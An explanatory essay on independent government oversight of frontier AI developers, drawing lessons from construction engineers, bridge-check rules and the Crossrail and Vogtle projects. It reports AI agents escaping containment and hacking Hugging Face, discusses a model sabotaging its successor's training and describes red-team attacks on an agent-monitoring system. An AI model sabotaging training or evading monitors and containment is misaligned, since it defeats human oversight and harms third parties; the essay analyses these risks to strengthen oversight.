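# Independent technical oversight of frontier AI developers by government

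## What an independent technical check is, and who performs one now

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Independent technical oversight means that people who could do the engineering themselves, but have no part in shipping the product, examine a developer's models and how it handles them, and report to someone outside the company. Governments already send examiners into nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). For frontier AI, governments have only parts of such a system, and an official who wants to know whether a new model is safe depends mostly on what the developer decides to disclose.

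The people who understand a frontier model best work for the company that stands to profit from releasing it. Little of their knowledge reaches officials, as became clear in November 2026 when Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, met reporters in Lisbon. She said that developers had filed the incident reports required by the EU's AI Act, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies did not always know what their own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) were doing.

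A developer may withhold what it knows about a model, or it may fail to discover a problem with it. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives both as reasons for outside scrutiny. Its example of withholding is the tobacco industry, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. It also argues that a model might do so many different things that no developer could check them all.

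Publishing more would help less than one might hope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the relevant details are confidential for good reasons, and that most readers could not interpret them anyway. Outsiders can also rarely tell from published results exactly what the test conditions were, or whether the company softened a bad finding before publishing it.

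A technical check is an examination of what a system does, or of how well its makers control it, that ends in a finding another competent person could test. It differs from policy advice, which recommends what the rules should be, from a financial audit, which examines accounts, and from a legal compliance review, which assesses whether a company's documents and conduct satisfy a statute. A company can pass a compliance review on the strength of its own answers. The Commission's first questions to developers under the AI Act were of this legal kind. It asked what they had in place, how they had used outside experts, and how they monitored a model once it was on the market. A technical check would start with someone trying to evade that monitoring to see whether it worked. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the Act's most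 demanding obligations rest on developers' self-declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

### Evaluation, inspection and audit

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models, published one on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the institute built a simulated company network, gave each model a machine connected to it but no login, and told the model to gain administrative control of the research systems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute listed many caveats, including that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human defenders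 watched the network, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The evaluation tested a narrow capability fairly precisely, but an official could not learn from it what OpenAI lets those models do inside the company, or who monitors them there.

That requires an *inspection*, an examination of a developer's systems, records, staff and practices, beyond the model itself. In March 2026, a staff member at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this kind of inspection an *embedded assessment*, in which outside evaluators get the same kind of access as an employee to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working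 in its offices.

An *audit* checks a developer against a stated standard or its own commitments. Illinois' SB 315, for instance, requires large frontier developers to publish a *safety framework* and to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. A safety framework is a developer's set of rules on which risks it measures and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

An auditor can check a company against its safety framework only as precisely as the framework is written, and the frameworks are vague. If a company has promised to act "as appropriate", an auditor will struggle to show that it broke the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies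 have since revised their frameworks (Anthropic issued a new version in February 2026), so the exact scores are out of date.

The literature does not keep auditing separate from inspection and evaluation. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices, with deep access to non-public information. This covers most of what an inspector does and much of what an evaluator does. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "audit" alone what a company's auditors examined.

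### Independent of whom

"Independent" can mean separate from the delivery team (the people whose job is to build and ship the product on time), from the company, or from the parts of government that buy or promote AI. A checker may be independent in one of these senses but not the others.

A developer's own safety team knows the model well and can see more of it than any outsider, and Anderljung and colleagues count developers' own risk assessments as a valuable resource for policymakers. But the team is not independent, because it is part of the company. The company pays its salaries and provides its computing budget, and the executives who receive its warnings also decide on the release.

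A developer's internal safety team is often only weakly separated from the delivery team. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for the involvement of internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. They could not tell from the frameworks who makes the final decision on steps such as pausing development, or who can veto them. These scores rate documents, and a company's practice may be better or worse. Still, a safety team with neither a veto nor an executive to argue for it can lose a dispute over a launch date without anyone outside the company learning of the dispute.

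Hiring an outsider solves less of this than it seems to. For scrutiny to count as independent, Anderljung and colleagues argue, the developer has to give up some control over four things:

- who does the checking, and who pays them;
- which questions they ask and by what methods;
- what they may see;
- what happens to the results.

A developer can stop any check by denying the evaluator access to its model. Even an evaluator outside the company may have to work to the developer's schedule, as SecureBio did with OpenAI. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release. It got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and narrowed the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

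A public body need not depend on a developer for income, but it has superiors of its own. A ministry that has bought a model, or that wants the national industry to grow, has a reason to prefer a clean result. In the United States, this concern has arisen at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was called CAISI until 2026 and the US AI Safety Institute before that. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. In CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official attributed a plan to move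 three senior CAISSI officials there to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The critics describe a risk and cite no known case of interference, but CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, which would make interference hard for outsiders to notice.

Brussels has the same problem, though probably in a milder form than Washington. The EU AI Office, the Commission body that supervises developers under the AI Act, also does innovation work. Virkkunen, who speaks for the office's enforcement, said at the Web Summit in Lisbon that the main priority now is to speed up AI development in Europe (ABC Color, *Bruselas*, 2026). But by her own account Europe depends on a few American companies for AI, so an office partial to European industry has no obvious reason to be lenient with OpenAI.

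### Who checks now

The list of existing checkers is short.

- The developers themselves run evaluations in-house and publish some of the results in a "system card", the report that comes with a new model. Details of how they reached those results can be scant.
- METR, Apollo Research and other small private evaluators test models by agreement with the developers. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for laws on independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.
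- CAISSI evaluates advanced models for safety and capability, and has a role in the US administration's scheme for testing them before deployment. It has no permanent leader.
- UK AISI, which began work in November 2023, is a directorate of the British science and technology ministry, according to the website of the AI Security Institute. It tests models before release and relies on developers' goodwill to get them. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed only after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).
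- The EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it followed up with more questions.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The public bodies are known for evaluation. Nonprofits carried out the two embedded assessments completed by the time Charnock and colleagues wrote, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, and METR took part in both.

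### What a test before release misses

Most outside evaluators receive a finished or nearly finished model, test it through a remote interface, and report around the time of the launch. By then the developer has usually been using the model for a while. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, in its research and operations, and it can last weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it to the public, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had an early version of its Mythos Preview model running internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. Outside evaluators often get only ten to fourteen days' notice before a release, Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research told NPR. With that notice,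 a model deployed internally six weeks before release could be in use for about a month before an outsider tested it.

What an internal model does in that month matters because it may have access to the training infrastructure, the security controls, the company's code and the pipeline that runs the safety tests. Delaney and colleagues worry about theft of the model and misuse by staff, but sabotage shows most clearly why a late test fails. Suppose a model helps write its successor's training code, produces some of the successor's training data, or grades the successor's answers. A flaw that a rogue employee or the model itself introduces at that stage becomes part of the next model. An evaluator who then receives the next model cannot see the data or code behind it. Such flaws could compound from one generation to the next.

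The tested model may also differ from the one that staff use inside the company. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions, without the safety filters that they put on public ones, and staff can work with these. Outside evaluators have tested some of these versions, and METR has also tested internal models. But the safety of internal use depends mostly on facts about the company, such as whether an agent can get round the limits on what it may do, whether the monitoring covers the actions that matter, and whether anyone follows up its alerts. Evaluators cannot establish these facts by questioning a model through a remote interface. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test through a weakness in the containment around them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

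Another problem with tying a check to release is that some models may never be released. Anthropic has said that it does not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because a release would also help their competitors. A rule that requires a test before public release would then miss the models that do the most work inside the company.

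Anderljung and colleagues would therefore have regular outside evaluations begin during training, while the results can still affect whether the developer continues. Early results would also show how securely the developer needs to guard the model, which someone could steal after training but before release.

Officials currently see little of this stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, found it unclear whether developers assess their internal systems the way they assess the ones they release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) still described policymakers as ill-equipped to measure the risks because they lack visibility. State laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice now call for reports on the risks of internal use, but developers write these reports themselves, and the two state laws set no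 minimum standard for the safety plans the reports describe. It is also unsettled whether the EU's AI Act covers incidents during testing before a model reaches the market. Specialists tend to think it does not, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, but a Commission official says the act can apply once a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

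## How independent engineers work in construction and infrastructure

Construction clients have long faced this problem. A contractor building a bridge knows more than anyone about its condition, but it also wants to finish on time and will soon cover the reinforcement with concrete, making the steel hard to inspect. The bank that lent the money and the ministry that will open the road usually cannot judge the work themselves, so they turn to an *independent engineer*. This is an engineer outside the delivery team who checks a project for someone who relies on it, such as a lender, a regulator or the public.

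The term "independent engineer" covers several jobs, which differ in who appoints the engineer, who pays, and what happens when the engineer objects. Some are less independent than the name suggests.

### The Engineer under a FIDIC contract

FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers, publishes standard construction contracts that clients in Africa, Asia and South America use for much of their infrastructure. The best known is the Red Book, for works that the client designs. It binds two parties, the Employer (the client) and the Contractor. It also creates the post of Engineer, usually filled by a consulting firm that the Employer appoints and pays. The Engineer gives instructions, inspects the work, certifies payments and decides claims, such as a request for more money because the ground was softer than expected from the surveys.

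Giving instructions on the Employer's behalf is simple enough, but deciding claims is more awkward for the Engineer, because the Employer pays the Engineer's fee and loses money when the Engineer decides in the contractor's favour.

FIDIC has changed its position on whether the Engineer must be impartial more than once. Before 1999 the Red Book expressly required impartiality, but FIDIC removed that requirement in 1999. Under the 1999 form the Engineer counted as acting for the Employer, according to Howard Kennedy's *The Employers Agent*, and was a wholly impartial intermediary only if the parties wrote that into the contract. FIDIC drafted a sentence for clients who wanted to add this. Even without it, the Engineer had to consult both sides, try to bring them to an agreement and, failing that, make a "fair determination" under the contract. The Engineer normally had 42 days from receiving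 a claim to approve or reject it, according to In Principle's *Engineer's determinations under the new 2017 FIDIC standard contracts*.

In 2017 FIDIC replaced those two paragraphs with more than two pages. The Engineer must now act "neutrally" when determining a claim, and does not need the Employer's consent first, according to Howard Kennedy's *FIDIC 2017 Books*. The rule on consent probably helps the contractor more than the requirement to act neutrally, because an Employer with a right of consent could block any decision that went against it, even if the Engineer wanted to be fair.

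It is unclear how much "neutrally" adds. Howard Kennedy notes that dictionaries give it roughly the same meaning as "independently" or "impartially", and that the drafters chose a new word to avoid old arguments over those two. The duty applies to determinations but not to payment certificates, according to Fenwick Elliott's *The role of the engineer in FIDIC contracts*. Outside determinations, the Engineer has no general duty to treat the two sides equally unless the contract's governing law imposes one.

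In the English case *Sutcliffe v Thackrah* (1974), an architect certified payment for defective work, the builder became insolvent, and the client sued the architect for the loss. The House of Lords held that a certifier must act fairly between client and builder, but that the client can still sue a certifier who is careless.

An Employer might even appoint one of its own staff as Engineer. The 2017 form does not expressly forbid this, according to Fenwick Elliott's *The Role of the Engineer in the FIDIC 2017 Editions*, although the firm finds it difficult to imagine an employee acting neutrally in a claim against their own employer. The contractor's main protection is probably the right to challenge the Engineer's determination, first before a dispute board and then in arbitration. If the Engineer always sides with the Employer, a board may overturn the decisions, and the Employer must then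 pay the claims and its own costs of fighting them.

### The lender's independent engineer

A bank that finances a toll road or a power station often has a claim only on the project itself, so it is repaid only if the project works. Before the bank signs, its engineer reviews the design, the technology, the main contracts and the technical assumptions in the financial model, such as a power station's output and maintenance costs. During construction, the engineer visits the site, checks each request to draw on the loan against the work done, and attends the final performance tests. The developer often hires its own engineer, called an owner's engineer, to check that the contractor and suppliers meet the specification. The owner's engineer works for the developer, so the bank does not rely on them.

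The lender usually chooses the independent engineer, and the developer usually pays. If the developer chose, it could pick the firm most likely to approve the project, and firms that wanted more of its work would have a reason to be lenient. The lender loses money if the engineer misses a serious defect, so it has a reason to choose a thorough firm. The developer pays because the review is a cost of borrowing, much as a house buyer pays for the bank's valuation. If the lender paid, it would be tempted to buy a cheaper review, and it would recover the fee through the price of the loan anyway.

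Paying the fee gives the developer little influence as long as it cannot dismiss the engineer, cut the scope of the work or withhold payment after an unfavorable report. Loan agreements typically set these terms in advance, and a developer who refuses to pay risks losing the loan.

The lender's engineer must tell the lender the truth about the project, but need not be fair to the developer as a FIDIC Engineer must be to a contractor. The lender's interests are narrower than the public's. A bank cares whether a bridge will earn enough in tolls to repay a twenty-year loan, and cares about a defect that will appear in year thirty only if it lowers the project's value before then. Bankers who earn a fee when the deal closes may also prefer not to hear bad news just before closing. A government that adopted this model would get an engineer independent of the developer, but it would have to write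 the public's interest into the engineer's instructions, since no lender would do so.

### The certifier in a public-private partnership

In a public-private partnership, a private company might finance and build a hospital. The government starts paying for it when it is ready for use, often over 25 years or more, so a lot of money depends on when somebody declares the hospital complete. The company wants an early date, and the government does not want to pay for a building with faulty ventilation.

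Neither the government nor the company should judge whether the building is complete, so they usually appoint an independent certifier together (often called an "independent tester" in British contracts) and share the fee. The certifier owes a duty to both, and often to the company's lenders, because the government's payments repay the loan. The certifier inspects the building against the completion tests in the contract and either issues the certificate or lists what is missing.

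Joint appointment lets each side veto a certifier it distrusts. It works best when the two sides want opposite things, as they do here. If the government were as keen as the company to open the hospital before an election, nobody involved would have a reason to insist on a strict certifier.

### Independent design checks and the bridge collapses of 1970

A design firm reviews its own calculations, but a reviewer who has the same office, method and deadline as the designer may also make the same mistake. In response to two accidents, Britain began sending major bridge designs to a second firm for review.

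In June 1970, part of the Cleddau Bridge at Milford Haven in Wales collapsed during construction, killing four workers. On 15 October that year, the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne also collapsed during construction, killing 35 people. Both were steel box-girder bridges, whose decks rest on long hollow beams of steel plate. Designers had taken up the technique quickly in the 1960s, and dozens more such bridges were on the way in the UK alone, according to the bridge engineer Firth in *Learning from history*. A third box-girder bridge, near Koblenz in Germany, collapsed in November 1971, killing 12.

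Three weeks after the Melbourne bridge collapse, the British government announced an independent technical committee. According to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1970), it was to have a distinguished scientist as chairman and three recognised authorities, one each on design practice, research and fabrication. The physicist Alec Merrison became its chairman. The committee had to decide whether the collapses meant that bridges about to be built should be reconsidered, write rules for designing and erecting bridges, and recommend research.

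The interim report on the Milford Haven collapse, which an MP quoted in Hansard (1975), traced the failure to a diaphragm, a steel plate that stiffens the hollow girder where it rests on a pier. The report found that the plate as designed was too weak for the compression it had to bear during erection, and that manufacture was not the primary cause.

Politicians disputed whether the government had checked this design. Gwynfor Evans, a Welsh MP who wanted the state to share the cost of rebuilding, told the Commons that five ministry officials had met about the design in March 1968, and that the Welsh Office had then written to the designers to say it was acceptable. The minister, Barry Jones, replied that officials had looked at the plans only because the county council needed consent to borrow, and had checked only that nothing seemed unreasonable. He said nobody in central government had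 checked the design in detail or told the council otherwise. By both accounts, officials had seen the plans, and some people later took this as approval. Similarly, if an AI regulator acknowledges a developer's safety report without testing anything in it, people could take the acknowledgement as approval.

Merrison's committee had its interim design rules ready by the summer of 1971, and they showed that bridges already carrying traffic might be at slight risk. The government restricted traffic on trunk-road bridges of this type until engineers had re-appraised them, and ordered the same re-appraisal for those under construction. According to an MP's question in Hansard (1971), 42 bridges were partly closed and 61 were delayed. The office responsible for each design did the re-appraisal, with extra help where needed, so designers were largely checking their own work against stricter rules.

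Independence came with the committee's recommendations on procedure. Firth lists four:

- an independent check of the engineer's permanent design;
- a similar outside check of how the contractor plans to put the bridge up, including its temporary works;
- a clear division of responsibility between engineer and contractor;
- enough qualified supervisors on site, from both.

The second is directly relevant to Milford Haven, where the plate failed under the forces imposed during erection. Merrison thought procedure could discourage "the results of stupidity, carelessness or incompetence", though he did not expect any code or contract to abolish them.

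The government could order these changes for its own roads. According to Hansard's *Bridges design studies*, it immediately applied some of the interim recommendations to work under its control and strongly urged others to adopt them. The Milford Haven bridge belonged to the county council, so the government had to press the council harder to make the changes. Evans quoted a Welsh Office letter of August 1971 that treated the council's permission to borrow as conditional on the new criteria. Jones denied that this was coercion. He argued that the council had no real choice anyway, because unions would not have let their members work on a weaker design and insurers might not have covered it.

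By Jones's figures, the delay and the stronger design helped raise the cost of the bridge from an estimated £3m to about £12m, although some of the increase was inflation. After the final report in 1973, ministers said they were arranging to implement its recommendations (Hansard, 1973). Technical memorandum BE 1/74 then covered independent checks of erection proposals and temporary works for major structures on trunk roads and motorways. It remained in force until 2002, when the Highways Agency's *Technical Approval of Highway Structures* (2002) merged it with the other approval rules.

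The British rules require a more independent checker for riskier structures. Under National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025, since superseded), another engineer from the same team may check a simple structure (Categories 0 and 1). A Category 2 structure needs a separate team, which may belong to the same firm, and a Category 3 structure needs a separate organisation. The designer proposes the category, and a technical approval authority, which agrees designs on behalf of the road owner, must accept it.

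The boundaries between categories depend on the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and the cost, but there is no formula for setting them. The Highways Agency's *Technical Approval of Highway Structures on Motorways and Other Trunk Roads* (1989) gave more definite guidelines. A structure could be put in the top category for any one of several features, including a span over 50 metres, an unconventional design, difficult foundations or an estimated cost above £2m at 1988 prices.

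The designer also proposes the Category 3 checker, subject to the authority's agreement. The authority judges the firm on its relevant experience and competence. Those criteria alone would not exclude a competent firm that depends on the designer for other work.

In Germany, a *Prüfingenieur* (checking engineer) is a senior structural engineer whom one of the federal states has licensed to check structural designs. In the classic arrangement, the local building authority, rather than the designer, assigns the Prüfingenieur to a project. The owner pays a fee from an official scale, so nobody can win the work by offering a cheaper or laxer check. The Prüfingenieur reviews the designer's calculations, often with separate comparison calculations, and visits the site to see whether the builders are following the checked drawings. The details vary by state, and for some buildings the owner may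 hire a state-recognised expert directly.

### Observers for a sponsor or a regulator

Some independent engineers advise on a project but have no power to approve or stop work. When a government pays for a large railway, it often sets up a company to deliver it, and ministers then learn about progress from that company. The sponsor, the body paying for the project, can appoint a *project representative* to check what the company reports. This is an engineering firm that reads the company's reports, attends its meetings, talks to its staff, and tells the sponsor whether to believe the forecasts. The sponsors of Crossrail, London's east-west railway, were the Department for Transport and Transport for London, and they gave this role to Jacobs. Only the sponsor can act on the project representative's warnings, through its control of the money or its agreement with the company.

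American state utility commissions decide how much of a new power station's cost an electricity company may charge its customers, but they get most of their information about construction from the company. Georgia's Public Service Commission therefore used an independent construction monitor for the two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant. The monitor followed the work on site, examined the schedule and budget, and testified at regular public hearings. The company commonly pays for such monitoring. The monitor cannot halt construction either, but the commission can refuse to let the company recover money it spent imprudently.

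These two roles come closest to the embedded assessments METR has carried out inside AI developers, where the assessors have long access to people and documents but no power over the decision. The American version has the advantage of public testimony. A sponsor can ignore a confidential warning without anyone outside knowing, which is harder for a commission that heard the warning in an open hearing.

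The table sets the roles side by side. Contracts and local rules vary, so it gives the usual arrangement.

| Role | Who appoints | Who pays | Owes a duty to | May see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDIC Engineer | Employer | Employer | Employer, but must determine claims fairly (1999) or neutrally (2017) | The site, materials, tests and contract records | Defective work, payment for work not done, and progress, by ordering a suspension |
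| Lender's independent engineer | Lender | Developer | Lender | Design, contracts, technical inputs to the financial model, the site | Loan payments, if the lender follows the advice |
| Independent certifier | Government and project company jointly | Both, in shares | Both, and often the lenders | The finished works and the completion tests | The start of the government's payments |
| Category 3 checker | Designer, with the approval authority's agreement | Designer or contractor, as a project cost | The client for the check; certifies to the approval authority | Agreed criteria, drawings and specification, but not the designer's calculation sheets | Construction, by withholding the check certificate |
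| Prüfingenieur | Building authority | Building owner, on an official scale | Building authority | Structural calculations, drawings, the site | Construction, through the building authority |
| Sponsor's project representative | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor | The delivery company's reports, meetings and staff | Nothing directly |
| Regulator's construction monitor | Regulator | Utility | Regulator | The site, schedule and budget | Nothing directly; the regulator can disallow costs |

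In most rows, the party under examination or the project as a whole pays the engineer. Engineers seem to have accepted this long ago and to rely instead on safeguards over who appoints the checker and who receives the report. Few entries in the "can stop" column are outright powers to order a stop. Most of these engineers have power because someone else has made a payment or permission conditional on their signature, which they can withhold.

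### One engagement from appointment to dispute

Suppose a ministry is building a road bridge with a main span of 60 metres. It hires a contractor under the 2017 Red Book, and a bank lends part of the money. The ministry adopts the British design approval rules, which clients other than the UK's road authorities may also use.

The ministry appoints the Engineer and names the firm in the contract, so bidders know before they set a price who will decide their claims. The Engineer may keep a named representative on site throughout the works. The Engineer can delegate most powers to the representative, but not the power to make determinations or issue notices to correct, as Fenwick Elliott points out. If the ministry wants to replace the Engineer, the contractor may raise reasonable objections. The designer proposes Category 3 and a checker from another firm, and the approval authority agrees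 to both.

Design review begins before the detailed calculations. The designer draws up an *approval in principle*, which records the loads the bridge must carry, the standards that apply, the methods of analysis and any departure from the standards. The checker also signs it, and can therefore object to an assumption before the calculations rely on it. The authority appraises the principles and signs the document. It does not review the calculations, and National Highways tells designers to leave them out of the submission.

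The checker does the calculations using a separate model of the bridge. The checker and the designer must not exchange calculation sheets, but they may compare results as they go and may use different methods. They work separately because an engineer who reads someone else's calculation tends to follow it, mistakes included. When both models give the same stress in the same plate, the agreement is some evidence that the figure is right.

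This method can miss errors in the approval in principle, because both firms work from it. If that document gives the wrong traffic load, both models will probably give the same wrong answer. A checker who thinks the agreed criteria need to change must report this to the designer and the authority during the check. Any later deviation from the approval in principle invalidates it until the authority agrees to a revision, and the approval lapses after three years if construction has not begun.

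When they finish, the designer and the checker each certify that they have done the work with due professional skill and care. The team leader and a principal of the firm sign each certificate and state their qualifications. The contractor may not build from the design until the authority has the certificates. The authority's acceptance does not relieve the designer or the checker of responsibility for errors.

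Once construction begins, the checking moves to the site. The Engineer's staff may enter at reasonable times, take measurements and examine materials, including in the workshop where the steelwork is made. They also read survey data, delivery notes, and the results of weld tests and of crushing concrete samples. The contractor must give notice before covering up any work. If the contractor pours concrete over steel that the Engineer has had no chance to see, the Engineer can make the contractor open up the concrete at the contractor's expense.

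The British rules add a *works examiner*, an organisation named in the contract to examine the construction independently. The works examiner tells the approval authority about any design change on site that affects the structure. Otherwise, the contractor may build a bridge that differs from the one the checker certified.

No inspector can watch everything, so the contractor and the Engineer agree on an inspection and test plan, which lists the stages of the work, the test each stage needs and who attends. Some stages are *hold points*, where work must stop until a named checker releases it, normally by signature. At a *witness point*, the contractor must tell the checker when the work or test will take place, but may go ahead if the checker does not attend.

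For a bridge pier, inspecting the steel reinforcement just before the concrete is poured would be a hold point, because afterwards nobody can inspect it without breaking the pier open. Taking samples of the wet concrete could be a witness point, since a laboratory will test the samples later and keep the results. Hold points belong where the next step would hide a defect or make it much more expensive to correct. For an AI model, the start of internal deployment and the public release are obvious candidates. Waiting for the checker can leave a crew and a concrete pump idle, so the plan fixes how much notice the contractor gives and how soon the checker must come. Too many hold points put pressure on the checker to sign without looking.

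Every month the contractor asks to be paid for the work it has done. Suppose it claims $10m. The Engineer's staff measure the work on site, compare it with the drawings and test records, and find that the contractor has done $8m worth. Perhaps the claim included beams still in the fabricator's yard, or a section of concrete that failed its test. The contract lets the ministry retain 5% of this $8m, or $0.4m, as security against defects, so the Engineer certifies $7.6m for payment.

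The ministry typically releases half of the retained money when it takes over the bridge and the rest when the period for correcting defects ends. If the Engineer had accepted the contractor's figure, the certificate would have been for $9.5m and the ministry would have paid $1.9m too much. If the contractor then became insolvent, the ministry might never recover the excess, which is roughly what happened to the client in *Sutcliffe v Thackrah*. The bank has its own engineer check the same month's work before it releases its part of the $7.6m, so the contractor has to satisfy two engineers with different clients.

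When the bridge is finished, the Engineer inspects and tests it, then issues a taking-over certificate, which may list minor defects for the contractor to fix. Under the British rules, the contractor and the works examiner also sign a certificate of construction compliance to confirm that the finished structure follows the agreed documents.

The contractor may still think it earned the other $2m. It can include the amount in its next monthly statement and, if the Engineer rejects it again, ask for a formal determination. The Engineer first consults both sides for up to 42 days to seek an agreement and, if they reach none, has another 42 days to decide. A party that disagrees must give notice within 28 days, or the determination becomes final. The dispute then goes to a board of one or three members, which normally has 84 days to decide, and from there to arbitration.

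Disputes about the design follow a shorter process. If the designer and the checker cannot settle a disagreement, they must immediately notify the approval authority, which resolves it. Under the 1989 rules, an issue the authority could not resolve went to the transport department's bridges division, whose head could issue a directive. A disagreement about whether a plate is strong enough is more urgent than the dispute over the contractor's $2m, because the contractor may not build from the design without the checker's certificate. The $2m dispute can wait a year for an arbitrator because the Engineer's determination binds both sides in the meantime and work on the bridge continues.

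## What failed engineering checks teach, and where the comparison with AI breaks down

Independent checkers have sometimes missed fatal defects or found serious problems without changing what happened next. Inquiries, auditors and regulators have recorded five such cases in detail. The first two projects were late and over budget rather than dangerous, but they show most clearly what can happen after a checker gives a warning.

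### Warnings that changed little

The central section of London's Crossrail was due to open in December 2018. Jacobs had worked inside the delivery company, Crossrail Ltd, since 2009 as the project representative of Crossrail's two sponsors, the Department for Transport and Transport for London (TfL).

On 10 January 2018, Jacobs reported a "significant risk" to Crossrail's planned December opening. On 1 March it called the risk high, because the schedule had almost no spare time and assumed a pace of work that the project had not sustained before. It repeated the warning in April and June. *Derailed* (2019), a report by the London Assembly's transport committee, compares these warnings with what other bodies were told at the time. TfL's board minutes for 30 January described the opening as "on track", and a briefing to the mayor on 26 March described it as "on target". Crossrail Ltd announced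 the delay on 31 August.

The sponsors had read the warnings. At the sponsors' meeting on 22 March, the department's officials remarked on how stark the assessment was, and in June the sponsors agreed to discuss fallback options. The committee accused TfL's commissioner of playing down the risks to the mayor, which TfL denied, according to Railnews' *Report says Crossrail warnings were ‘watered down’* (2019). Even if true, the accusation does not explain why the department did so little, since it had the reports itself.

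A better explanation is that the sponsors had few ways to act. They had given Crossrail Ltd so much autonomy that they had little contractual power over it, according to the National Audit Office's *Completing Crossrail* (2019). By June 2017 they had concluded that using the remedies in their agreement would not help. They had other evidence that the date was doubtful. In February 2018 the programme director told them that the schedule was meant "to drive behaviour", and that the main contractors' own programmes, added together, would end in 2020.

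Accepting the warning in January would have saved some money, but probably not most of the overrun, because costs had been rising since 2015. During 2018 Crossrail Ltd cut its planning and risk staff because it expected to finish, and later struggled to replace them. It also gave up construction time to test trains whose software was not ready. The project had £14.8bn of funding in 2010. By July 2021 the forecast cost was £18.9bn, according to the National Audit Office's *Crossrail* (2021). The central section opened in May 2022. The Assembly's committee recommended that sponsors decide at the outset how they will respond to a reviewer's recommendations.

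Georgia's Public Service Commission had more power than Crossrail's sponsors because it could disallow wasteful spending. In August 2009, William Jacobs, a nuclear engineer from the consultancy GDS Associates (not the firm Jacobs), began monitoring the Vogtle nuclear plant for the commission. The electricity company, Georgia Power, paid for his work, according to James Magazine. He had to report problems and changes in the forecast cost and schedule to the commission.

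His testimony shows how much a monitor can learn from ordinary project records. Roetger and Jacobs (2020), in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, counted the schedule's "hard constraints", dates that a planner fixes by hand so the software cannot move them when earlier work runs late. The schedule for the first reactor had two in late June 2020 and 121 by the end of August. In mid-July the company expected to complete an important pressure test nine days ahead of plan, but finished it 37 days behind. Over eight weeks it closed more than 1,700 packages of work, but the number still open fell by only 189 because new ones kept arriving. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that monitors later found thousands of incomplete inspection records, and that one monitor estimated the backlog had added about $500m to the cost.

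The commission made its most important decision in December 2017, after the main contractor, Westinghouse, had gone bankrupt. The staff team that monitored the project testified that finishing it was "no longer economic", and that any total above about $9bn would leave customers worse off than cancelling it. The company wanted approval for $12.2bn. The commissioners' separate advisory staff agreed with the $9bn ceiling in *Commissioner Advisory Staff Recommendations* (Sewell, Epps and colleagues, 2017).

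The commission voted unanimously to continue, on conditions that would reduce the company's revenue by $1.7bn over the life of the plant, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *2017 News Releases*. POWER reported that commissioners cited poor management as one reason for lowering the company's permitted return. But they accepted the company's revised cost and schedule as reasonable. The chairman, Stan Wise, called fuel diversity and the plant's long-term benefits "the overriding factor", according to World Nuclear News' *Georgia PSC approves Vogtle completion*.

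The decision weakened the commission's control over later spending. It deemed construction costs of up to $7.3bn reasonable in advance, subject to an earlier settlement with Georgia Power, although its monitoring staff had advised it to wait until the second reactor was running, according to a later commission order. The reactors began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, the first about seven years late. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation* (2023) settled what customers would pay, and Georgia Power bore part of the overrun.

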